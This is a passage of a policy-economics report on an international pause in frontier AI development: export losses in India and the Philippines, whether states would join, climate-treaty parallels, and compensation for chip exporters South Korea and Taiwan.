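| Share of GDP | About 5% | More than 8% |
| Jobs in the industry | Nearly 6 million | 1.9 million |
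| Latest annual growth in exports | 12.8% | 5% |

India's export figures cover the year to March 2026 and come from its central bank, as reported in Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The industry group Nasscom uses a wider definition and puts technology exports at $264.4 billion. The Philippine figures are for 2025 and come from SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*.

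India's exports are still growing fast, but revenue at its ten largest listed firms rose only 3.6%. A likely reason is that multinationals are doing more of the work in their own Indian offices, called global capability centres. The listed firms' results and share prices are therefore a poor guide to India's total earnings.

Hiring has slowed much more than exports. Singh (2026), in *The great IT reset*, cites Nasscom figures that the industry added 135,000 jobs in the latest financial year, compared with 445,000 four years earlier. It now recruits about 180,000 new graduates a year, down from about 380,000 at the peak. Some of the fall is a return to normal after the pandemic boom in demand. According to IANS's *India IT Sector Growth Muted Over AI Disruptions* (2026), the ratings agency Crisil expects revenue growth to stay muted until March 2028 because of weak client spending, geopolitical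 uncertainty and AI.

In the Philippines, the industry is also growing but needs fewer new workers. Contact centres employed 1.68 million people in 2025 and added more than 60,000 jobs that year, according to SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI*. But in July IBPAP, which represents the wider outsourcing industry, cut its 2028 revenue target from $59 billion to $43.3–50.5 billion and its jobs target from 2.5 million to 1.85–2.14 million. The low end of the new jobs target is below the wider industry's current employment.

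Job losses can be hard to see in Philippine data because companies can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them (Ammachchi, *The Philippine Paradox*, 2026). Former employees of the call-centre company TTEC allege that this happened after the American telecoms company Verizon ended its contract, though the contract may have ended for reasons unrelated to AI. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), J.C. Punongbayan sees entry-level jobs as the main challenge, even though total employment is still rising.

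### Losses a pause would not reverse

Much of the damage to these industries comes from AI that customers already have. ICICI Securities estimates that current tools raise productivity by 20–40% in coding, testing, support and back-office work, according to Business Today's *Why stock market is jittery over AI*. Singh (2026) reports in *Disrupting the disruptor* that clients are asking for discounts of the same size. They would keep asking during a pause, because many contracts have yet to come up for renewal.

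A fall in Indian technology shares shows how this can happen without a new frontier model. Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its Claude Cowork agent to jobs in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. India's main technology share index then fell 19% over the seven trading sessions to 13 February. Most pause designs would still let companies build such tools on existing models.

A pause could speed up some job losses at first, because chips freed from research could be used to run existing AI, making it cheaper. Companies that use call centres might then replace more human agents with AI than they would have at the old price.

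Stronger models would threaten work that current ones can't do reliably, such as running a software project with little supervision or settling a complicated complaint. A pause could protect exports of this work. The brokerage Motilal Oswal estimated in February that AI would eliminate 9–12% of the Indian IT services industry's revenue over four years, according to Asia Financial's *Anthropic’s New Tools Show AI Risk to Indian IT Services Revenues*. It did not say how much of that loss depended on models that did not exist yet.

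### What a two-year delay is worth

Suppose India exports $200 billion of these services a year and would lose 10% of that to AI within four years. Half of the loss would come from existing models, so a pause would not prevent it. The other half, $10 billion a year, would come from future models and build up evenly over the four years. A pause would delay this second half by two years.

| Year | Future-model loss without a pause, $ billion | Loss with a two-year delay, $ billion | Income kept, $ billion |
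|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

India keeps $20 billion in total, the eventual yearly loss multiplied by the two years of delay. At an 8% interest rate, that is worth about $16 billion today.

The benefit to the country is smaller because people who lose these jobs can find other work. The next table assumes that they and their employers would recover half of the lost income. It uses rounded GDPs of $4 trillion for India and $500 billion for the Philippines.

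| | India | Philippines, low case | Philippines, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exports at risk from future models | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Yearly loss when complete | $10 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Income kept by a two-year delay | $20 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit after other earnings | $10 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Benefit as a share of one year's GDP | 0.25% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

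The high case reflects the Philippines' dependence on contact centres, where AI may be able to take over whole jobs. IBPAP's new revenue range for 2028 is 14–27% below its old target, so a 15% loss is plausible. But existing AI models and ordinary business problems probably explain much of the lower target.

A pause would also delay growth in the rest of the economy. In the IMF economists' model from the previous section, AI adds 1.0–3.0% to emerging Asia's GDP after ten years. If half of that gain needs new models, then by the same rule a two-year delay would cost 1–3% of one year's GDP. The exports protected by a pause would be worth even 1% of GDP only if future models threatened 20% of India's exports or 12.5% of the Philippines'. India would therefore probably lose overall, while the Philippines could gain if the high case is right and the growth effect is small.

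The growth estimate may be too high for the Philippines. In the IMF model, a large number of AI-exposed office jobs is a chance to raise productivity. But if a Filipino call-center agent can handle twice as many calls, the American client may pay for half as many agents, in which case most of the gain goes to the client.

A weaker American economy would reduce the benefit for both countries. About 70% of the Indian technology industry's sales come from the United States. If a halt reduced American GDP by 1.1–1.7% and those sales fell in proportion, India would lose $3–5 billion over two years. The loss could be larger, because companies often cut technology budgets by more than their other spending. The brokerage Nirmal Bang warns that Indian firms could suffer whether AI adoption slows or speeds up, according to Business Today's *TCS, Infy, HCL Tech, TechM, LTM, Coforge, Mphasis*. A pause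 would also reduce some of the paid work these firms do installing AI for clients.

### India's own AI plans

India's government has chosen 20 domestic AI model projects to support, and by July it had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*.

A cap on training would not affect most of these projects. Reaching the limit of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. If India split its 9.3 million hours evenly among the 237 projects, each would get about 39,000 hours, or a seventh of the limit. Sarvam AI's largest model has 105 billion weights, and training it would pass the limit after about 1.6 trillion tokens if the model used every weight for each token. A ban on research into better general-purpose models would affect far more of the programme.

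India may lose more from reduced data centre investment than it gains from delayed export losses. The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for India by 0.6 percentage points to 7.0%, citing domestic demand, services and AI investment. If AI investment explains a third of that increase and a pause removed that contribution for two years, India would lose about 0.4% of one year's GDP, compared with the 0.25% gain from delayed export losses. India has also offered data centres a 20-year tax break, so its government clearly expects the industry to grow.

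### Why a country that gains might not campaign

Indian officials reject a pause of India's own AI research. "We are not at the frontier end of it", sources at the IT ministry said in September, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They were asked about India slowing down, so their reply does not show whether India would object if only the United States and China stopped. Ravi Venkatesan of the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian think tank, told CNA in *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". A pause that kept existing models available would be compatible with his view.

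Some Indians want their government to go further. When leaders of the BRICS countries met in New Delhi in September, their declaration called for access to AI and safety but did not ask for restraint on frontier development. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, argued that India should call for a temporary pause with independent checks, as long as the pause did not preserve the American and Chinese lead.

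India has good reason not to lead such a campaign. It relies on American models, and in June it asked Washington for protection against sudden cut-offs (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). The Indian government says Washington pledged that access would continue (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). Campaigning against the Trump administration's AI policy could put that promise at risk, along with India's largest export market.

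The people who would gain are also hard to organise. A graduate who gets a job in 2028 because better AI arrived late will probably never know that the delay helped, but executives know what their companies would lose if clients came to see them as old-fashioned. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, describes the industry's future as a shift "from capacity to capability", meaning that workers will do more valuable work with AI. IBPAP would struggle to promote that message to American clients while asking for a pause to protect its members from AI.

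The Philippine government does not appear to have taken a public position on a pause. It could get most of the benefit without doing anything, because the models that threaten its call-centre jobs come mainly from American laboratories. If the United States and China agreed to a pause, those jobs would be safer for a while.

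## Turn costs into willingness to join

A country joins a pause if it expects to be better off as a member than as an outsider, given what other countries do. The cost of a pause to a country therefore doesn't determine whether it would join. A chip exporter such as South Korea could lose heavily from a pause, but it would suffer most of those losses whether or not it joined, so they don't affect its choice. The Philippines could likewise gain from a pause without joining.

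A state can also oppose a pause and still join it. Korea might lobby the United States and China not to agree to one, then sign quickly if they did.

### Payoffs for four kinds of state

The next table uses invented figures, loosely based on the earlier estimates, for a five-year halt to frontier training and research. In each row, one state decides whether to join the other three in pausing. A disaster would cost each state ten years' GDP. The chance of a disaster falls by one percentage point if the leader joins, 0.5 points if the follower does, 0.2 points if the chip exporter does and 0.01 points if the low-cost state does.

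| % of one year's GDP | Loss whether or not it joins | Extra income lost by joining | Advantage over rivals given up by joining | Value of the safety its joining adds | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| Follower | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Chip exporter | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Low-cost state | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

No state joins, because each can enjoy the safety provided by the others without joining. The low-cost state has the clearest reason to free ride in this way. If the other three joined, it would get safety worth 17% of its GDP without joining, and its own membership would add only 0.1%. But if all four joined, the leader, the follower and the low-cost state would each gain 9–14% of GDP compared with nobody joining, while the exporter would lose about 1%.

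The two largest states, the leader and the follower, could decide differently if the treaty took effect only once both joined. Either could then stop the pause by refusing, so neither could refuse and still benefit from the other's restraint. The leader would now be comparing a joint pause with a continued race. In a joint pause it gains 15 in safety and loses 8 in income, and neither state pulls ahead, so it is 7 better off. The follower is 11 better off. Both would therefore sign, but each would still gain 2 by breaking the agreement undetected, which is why Gan's model depends so heavily on inspections.

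Two other changes are a penalty for countries that stay out and a higher estimate of the risk. The penalty is 1 for the leader, 3 for the follower, 4 for the exporter and 1 for the low-cost state. The leader's penalty is small because it designs most of the chips that others would withhold. The higher estimate doubles the value of safety.

| Net gain from joining, % of one year's GDP | Neither change | Penalty | Higher risk | Both |
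|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | −2 | −1 | 8 | 9 |
| Follower | −2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Chip exporter | −1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Low-cost state | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, every country except the leader joins under the penalty, and every country except the low-cost state joins under the higher risk estimate. But the penalty may have little effect unless the leader helps enforce it, because other countries can't withhold chips that American companies sell. Negotiators would probably have to convince the leader of the risk first and use penalties on other countries later.

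### What climate agreements suggest

Climate negotiators have faced the same problem for more than thirty years. In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta sorted states by how much pollution harms them and how much reducing it costs them.

| | Cheap to act | Expensive to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Badly harmed** | Pusher, which campaigns for strict rules | Intermediate, which wants rules but hesitates to pay |
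| **Little harmed** | Bystander, with little interest either way | Dragger, which resists |

When tested on negotiations over ozone and acid rain, the scheme fit fairly well. For an AI pause, the harm from AI is mostly a matter of belief. President Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, so under him the United States is a dragger. Under a president who feared AI, it would be an intermediate, even though a pause would cost the country the same.

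The economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties can last without a world government to enforce them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) defines a stable treaty as one that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Three countries that cut together each gain 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left loses its 0.5. But a fourth country gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so the agreement stops at three members, even if a hundred countries would benefit. Barrett concluded that a treaty can usually attract many members only if it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

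William Nordhaus proposed a way around this problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, no effective agreement lasts without a penalty, but a tariff of a few per cent can sustain a large club if the carbon price is moderate. A very high carbon price would need a much larger tariff.

The record of climate treaties mostly supports Barrett. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries but had no effective penalty for staying out. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its government put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion. Russia ratified, but its target required almost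 nothing because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. Nearly every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each one choose its own target and does not punish those that miss it. Even so, the United States has left it twice.

Oil exporters are the closest parallel to Korea and Taiwan. Saudi Arabia spent years demanding compensation for the oil revenue it would lose if other countries burned less. It won treaty language about minimising harm to countries that depend on fossil fuels, but no payments for lost sales. It still joined the Kyoto Protocol in January 2005, after Russia's ratification had guaranteed that it would take effect. Membership cost Saudi Arabia very little because, as a developing country, it had no emissions limit. It would have lost the same oil sales if it had stayed out. A chip exporter might also join a pause without compensation, but a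 pause would probably require it to do something costly, such as refusing some customers.

Statistical studies find that cost is only one influence on whether countries join. Fredriksson and Gaston (2000) found that countries with more civil liberties ratified the 1992 climate convention sooner. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2010) studied more than 250 environmental agreements and found that international influences, such as how many other countries had already ratified, affected ratification more than a country's own characteristics did. Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum (2020) found that Paris targets were more ambitious in democracies and in countries vulnerable to climate change, and weaker in countries that earn more from coal. Most of the agreements in the first two studies cost little to ratify, so their findings may apply less to a pause that costs Korea a tenth of its income.

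### Where the comparison with climate fails

Every economy emits greenhouse gases, but almost all the frontier AI laboratories are in the United States and China. In Barrett's example, the agreement stops growing at the smallest group that gains by acting. For AI, that group might be just two countries, which would make agreement easier. But while a climate treaty loses about 2% of its effect if a country with 2% of emissions stays out, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the broader of the two treaty drafts, argues that a single reckless project outside a pause could cancel out the caution of every member.

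A few companies make the machines, memory and processors that a frontier laboratory needs, so members could threaten to cut off an outsider's supply. Climate negotiators have no such threat because nobody can cut off a country's supply of carbon. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that could not replace them would fall further behind each year. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are a closer parallel, because a small number of companies made them. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The ban probably helped, but so did affordable substitutes and money for poorer countries.

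Governments also agree much less about the danger of AI than about the danger of climate change. They approve the main conclusions of the UN's climate reports line by line, but no comparable process produces an agreed probability of an AI disaster. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Two governments that disagree about this risk could accept the same economic estimates and still make different decisions about joining a pause.

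### Denying chips and trade to outsiders

To press countries to join, the MIRI team would have members refuse to sell outsiders AI chips, chip-making machines and some raw materials. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, because companies there could otherwise undercut members' companies by skipping safety costs. Countries with many advanced chips might face sanctions and visa bans if they refused to join. Countries that joined would get access to members' supervised computing. Poorer countries would also get technical help, and richer members would pay more of the cost of monitoring, because the team thinks that cost could otherwise deter small states.

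If a country outside the agreement seemed close to superintelligence, the penalties would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that members might have to use military force. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

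The obvious objection is that this is coercion. A government that doubts the risk would see powerful countries using threats to protect their own lead, and a strike on its data centres could start the kind of war that a pause should help prevent. Penalties can also fail. The MIRI team cites North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a country that breaks the rules, but North Korea accepted severe sanctions and still has nuclear weapons.

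Large targets can also find substitutes or retaliate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may legally buy because it is trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is many years behind, so withholding chips would still hurt it, but probably less each year. China did not reinstate its suspended ban on selling critical minerals to the United States after Washington's November rule on rented computing. But Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said China could still act later, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

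Chip exporters would pay for much of the penalty themselves, through lost sales to non-members. Korea sells about $750 billion of chips a year, and the earlier estimate for a halt assumed that half of those sales depend on AI and that prices would fall by 45%. If non-members would have bought a tenth of the AI-related chips, refusing to sell to them would cost Korea about $21 billion a year. Over five years that is about 4% of one year's national income, close to the 3% in the payoff table. If non-members would have bought a fifth, the loss would be about 8%, and the table's penalty of 4 would no longer be enough to get the exporter to join. The penalty is therefore hardest to sustain at the start, when the most customers are outside, though compensation could make up the difference.

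### The argument that selfish states would want a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim, usually made by critics of a pause, that each state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The paper argues that this holds only if the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be small enough compared with the benefit of winning. Most of the damage from an ordinary weapon falls on the enemy, but an AI system that nobody controls also threatens the country that built it.

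In their model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or pause. This is what a state expects to get:

Expected value = chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here s is the state's safety level and r is its rival's. Each equals 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

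Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, W is 1, and the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take. A follower that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, racing is then worth the risk unless losing control is at least 2.8 times as bad as winning is good.

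| How bad losing control is, compared with the value of winning | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.8 times | Both race |
| 2.8 to 4.3 times | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race |
| More than 4.3 times | Both pause |

A large lead can produce a fourth result, in which the leader pauses and the follower races alone. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning, it will pause whatever the follower does, but the follower will race unless losing control is at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good.

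In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower is harder to persuade than the leader, because somebody still wins after a joint pause, with the same odds as before, so the leader keeps its advantage. The leader was harder to persuade in the earlier example of an American–Chinese race, where a pause helped the follower catch up. A negotiator therefore needs to know which effect each government expects.

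The 2.8 threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, it would rise to about 4.8. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, it would fall to about 1.7. The model also includes only two states, which agree on how bad a loss of control would be, and it leaves out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues expect adding more states to make a pause harder. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

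Their evidence that governments are growing more worried is mixed. They cite polls, open letters, the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Their research group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes in *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper, that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

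Yudkowsky and Soares go further on their website, arguing that any government that understood the threat would want to sign because superintelligence would kill everyone. They admit that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might be reckless enough to race. Fear of war could also make a pause more attractive to such a leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether the United States could reach superintelligence without China first launching a preventive war.

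### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, neither government has acted as if the risk outweighed the value of winning. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The same weekend, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year and said others wanted to stop American progress because of it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

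The follow-up in Shenzhen on 19 November also produced no known commitment to slow down. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no limit on development. Neither government has explained how their understanding on human control of military decisions would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

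War on the Rocks (2026) describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They don't limit either country's AI development, and they include no verification. Such measures can lead to further steps, but slowly. The American–Soviet hotline of 1963 led to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, but the two sides didn't agree to set these up until 1987.

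In terms of the payoff table, the two governments have accepted measures that cost almost no income and give up no advantage. Either government would do this if it wanted a pause but didn't yet trust the other, or if it never wanted a pause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times.

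According to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), Trump said after the November summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A halt would do that: in the earlier example, American households lose $2.8 trillion in shares even if investors trust the end date. A slower pace might avoid losses on that scale.

### Similar costs, different positions

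Excluding the effect of slower productivity growth, a halt would cost China, the European Union and the UAE similar shares of GDP, between 0.3% and 0.7% a year. Their governments have nevertheless responded differently to calls for a slowdown. Ursula von der Leyen backed pacing frontier AI development, Emirati officials said nobody would slow down, and China attacked "fear-mongering" without accepting or rejecting a joint pause.

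Other motives explain these positions better than cost does. The EU worries about depending on American models, the UAE wants to replace some of its oil income, and China suspects that a pause would preserve the American lead.

Governments also consider who bears the losses. A loss of 1% of GDP spread across a whole population may provoke less resistance than a smaller loss that falls on a few large companies or on millions of people whose savings are in chip shares.

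Beliefs and governments can change much faster than costs. The United States would lose the same income from a halt in January as from one in November, but Democrats will control Congress by January, and some of them want a pause at the top of the agenda. Another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could shift opinion further. An analyst should therefore estimate costs and willingness to join separately, and revise the estimate of willingness after every election or serious accident.

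## Design compensation for the countries that lose most

By the earlier estimates, a halt to frontier training and research would cost South Korea about $340 billion a year in income and Taiwan about $27 billion. No environmental treaty has raised anything close to that much. But most of the loss would happen whether or not the two countries joined, so persuading them to join might cost only about $24 billion a year.

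### Which losses qualify, and against what baseline

Joining the pause would cost South Korea only the sales it then had to refuse to non-members. That would be about $21 billion a year if non-members would otherwise have bought a tenth of its AI-related chips. The same calculation for Taiwan gives about $3 billion, assuming that half of its circuit exports depend on AI and half of their value stays on the island.

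The governments paying compensation might offer more than this minimum, because Korea and Taiwan could otherwise lobby against a pause before it was agreed. They might cover the losses of households, or of households and the two countries' governments, but not those of companies. The table uses the Bank of Korea's estimate of who gains from the chip boom and applies the same split to Taiwan.

| Loss covered under a halt, $ billion a year | South Korea | Taiwan | Total |
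|---|---|---|---|
| Sales refused to non-members | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Household income | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Household and government income | 129 | 10 | 139 |
| All lost income | 340 | 27 | 367 |

A milder shock would cost much less. The Bank of Korea's October scenario, which The Straits Times reported, puts lost chip exports at $50–100 billion.

The choice of baseline affects compensation even more than the choice of which losses to cover. Korea's $340 billion loss is measured from 2026 prices. If the baseline were the trend of the past decade, Korea would get nothing, because the boom has added about $430 billion a year to its income, so its income after a halt would still be $90 billion above the trend. With a baseline under which Korea's loss grows in line with forecast AI spending, its claim for 2028 would be about $560 billion.

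The fairest baseline would probably be an independent forecast published before negotiations began. It should include the likely fall in memory prices when new factories open in 2027 and 2028.

Windfall profits are a good reason not to compensate companies in the first year. The Bank of Korea expects Korean companies to save about $200 billion of their gains from the boom. Their share of the loss from a halt would be about $194 billion a year, so those savings would cover it for roughly a year. A fund could treat the first year's loss like the excess on an insurance policy, which the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything.

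### How the Multilateral Fund pays

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on equipment for a new coolant and the equipment saves it $200,000 in running costs, the incremental cost is $800,000. The factory keeps selling refrigerators, so it has no lost sales to claim for.

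Every three years, a technical panel estimates how much developing countries need, and the treaty's members then agree on a budget. Richer members contribute based on the scale that sets their UN dues. A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones approves the spending, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023).

Countries pledged $5.14 billion to the fund between 1991 and 2025, and it paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The world has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The fund, the treaty's trade ban and affordable substitutes all contributed to the phase-out.

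Even this fund gets less than its technical panel recommends. In November, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. The panel had estimated that $1.23–1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) criticised the committee for leaving money unspent.

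The new budget is about $232 million a year. Compensating Korea and Taiwan for refused sales alone would cost about 100 times as much, and replacing all their lost income would cost almost 1,600 times as much. The four main climate funds have approved $34 billion in total, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Multilateral Climate Funds Joint Results Report* (2025). Korea and Taiwan would lose that much income in about five weeks.

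### Why lost sales are harder to pay for

An inspector can visit a factory and check that it has bought a new machine, but nobody can observe the sales that would have happened without a treaty. The machine is also a one-time expense, while a chip maker would lose sales every year. And once a refrigerator factory has changed its coolant, it has little reason to change back, whereas a memory maker would want to sell to AI laboratories again as soon as the payments stopped.

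A fund that paid only for equipment would therefore give Korea and Taiwan very little. It might cover the cost of converting AI memory and packaging lines to other products. If that cost were $20 billion (an assumed figure), the fund would replace about three weeks of the two countries' lost income.

The Multilateral Fund has sometimes paid producers to close plants, which is closer to what chip makers would want. In 2013 it agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end most production of a group of refrigerants by 2030. But even that payment was capped, and China had to close factories in return.

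Governments have been much less willing to pay for losses that have no such limit. The UN's Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage helps developing countries deal with harm from climate change, such as storm damage, and relies on voluntary contributions. Countries have pledged $817 million, but pledged only $16 million of that in 2025, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). By late June 2026 the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. That is 11 times the $250 million set aside for its first phase. Oil exporters asked for years to be paid for oil they would not sell, but they received nothing.

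Korea would probably do better to ask for a fixed sum in return for specific duties, such as refusing certain customers and admitting inspectors, than to ask for the value of its lost sales.

### Three ways to divide the bill

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union agreed to cover the lost income of households and governments, at $139 billion a year.

If the payers divided the bill in proportion to GDP, each would pay 0.19% of its GDP, which is about $60 billion for the United States, $39 billion for China and $41 billion for the EU. Governments rarely give this much to other countries, even though the percentage looks small. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that the UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, and only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023. The EU might also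 object that it has few of the laboratories that make a pause necessary.

The United States, China and the EU could instead divide the bill in proportion to the AI spending each would cancel. The earlier estimates of that spending are $324 billion for the United States and $45–90 billion for China. With an assumed $10 billion for the EU, the shares would be about $112 billion, $23 billion and $3 billion. American companies with no new servers to deduct would pay about $41 billion more in corporate tax in the first year, which would cover more than a third of the American share. But the payment would also raise the American loss from a halt by a fifth to a third, and the US government is already the hardest to persuade.

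Chip makers would probably end up paying most of any levy on chips. This weakens the argument that a levy is fairer because foreign buyers would be paying $340 billion a year less for Korean chips. If memory makers keep their factories running and can sell everything they make at $55 a chip, buyers will still pay only $55 in total after governments add a $10 levy. The memory maker would then get $45, and Korea would be funding its own compensation. A charge based on how many chips each company bought in 2026 would avoid this, because it would not add to the cost of buying another chip.

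Whichever method they chose, the payers would be giving money to two rich economies. Replacing all the lost income of Korea and Taiwan would cost far more than all official development aid, which was a little over $210 billion in 2024. The government of a country such as Kenya could reasonably ask why Korea should get more help than it does. The payers could partly answer this objection by setting aside some of the money for poorer members. A twentieth of the $139 billion would be about $7 billion a year, or 30 times the Multilateral Fund's new budget. It could pay for electricity, training and local data to help these countries use existing AI.

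### What form the payment should take

Different countries would want different things, and some of the most valuable cost the payer little money.

| Form of payment | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Governments and households that lose chip income | The payer can stop once the recipient has given up its bargaining power |
| Guaranteed chip purchases | Memory makers with chips they cannot sell | They build up a stockpile and keep factories running |
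| Loans | Economies that expect income to recover after a short pause | The borrower still bears the loss |
| Access to existing models | Developing countries and others that depend on foreign AI | The provider can cut off access |
| Shared safety research | China and other countries with their own laboratories | Some of it may help to build more capable models |
| Security commitments | Taiwan | A later government may not honour them |

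Loans would suit Korea less well than they seem to, because its chip makers already have large savings and its government would still owe the money if prices never recovered. Loans might suit smaller suppliers that need to change products. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) describes a decision to use revolving funds, which lend repayments out again, alongside grants for energy efficiency.

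Guaranteed purchases could cost the payers less than cash compensation. In the earlier example of a halt, 22.5% of Korea's chips have no buyer at the old price, so the price of all its chips falls by 45%. Buying the surplus at the old price would keep the price of the rest from falling. This would cost about $169 billion a year, half of what Korea would otherwise lose. The payers would also have to buy the surplus from American, Japanese and Chinese memory makers, or those chips would still push the price down. Phone makers would keep paying today's very high prices.

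These purchases could also make the end of a pause more dangerous. After five years, governments would own a large stock of memory, and the factories would be ready to make more. Laboratories could then build data centres much faster than if the industry had shrunk. Governments could limit the guarantee to ordinary memory for phones and PCs, but factories that make it can often switch some production to AI memory later.

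Paying factories to make fewer chips would avoid the stockpile. If the unsold chips would have earned a margin of 76%, replacing the lost profit would cost about $128 billion a year. But Korea's real GDP would then fall by about 4.5%, and suppliers and workers would need help too.

### Trading AI for restraint

The report by Dennis and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, sets out three ways to share the benefits of AI.

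Countries could share the resources used to build AI, such as compute, data and trained staff. Compute is the hardest to share during a pause, because the recipient could use it to train a frontier model. Renting it through the cloud is safer than giving away chips, since the provider can check what customers are doing and cut off their access.

They could also share access to finished models, through subsidies or lower prices in poor countries. In January 2025, a standard $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Providing access would cost American laboratories relatively little during a halt, because they would have spare chips.

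The remaining option is to share the money AI earns. Governments could tax AI profits and spend the proceeds on aid, or an international fund could own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage that such a fund would be worth most when AI was disrupting economies most. In a pause, however, the fund would lose value just when chip exporters needed compensation.

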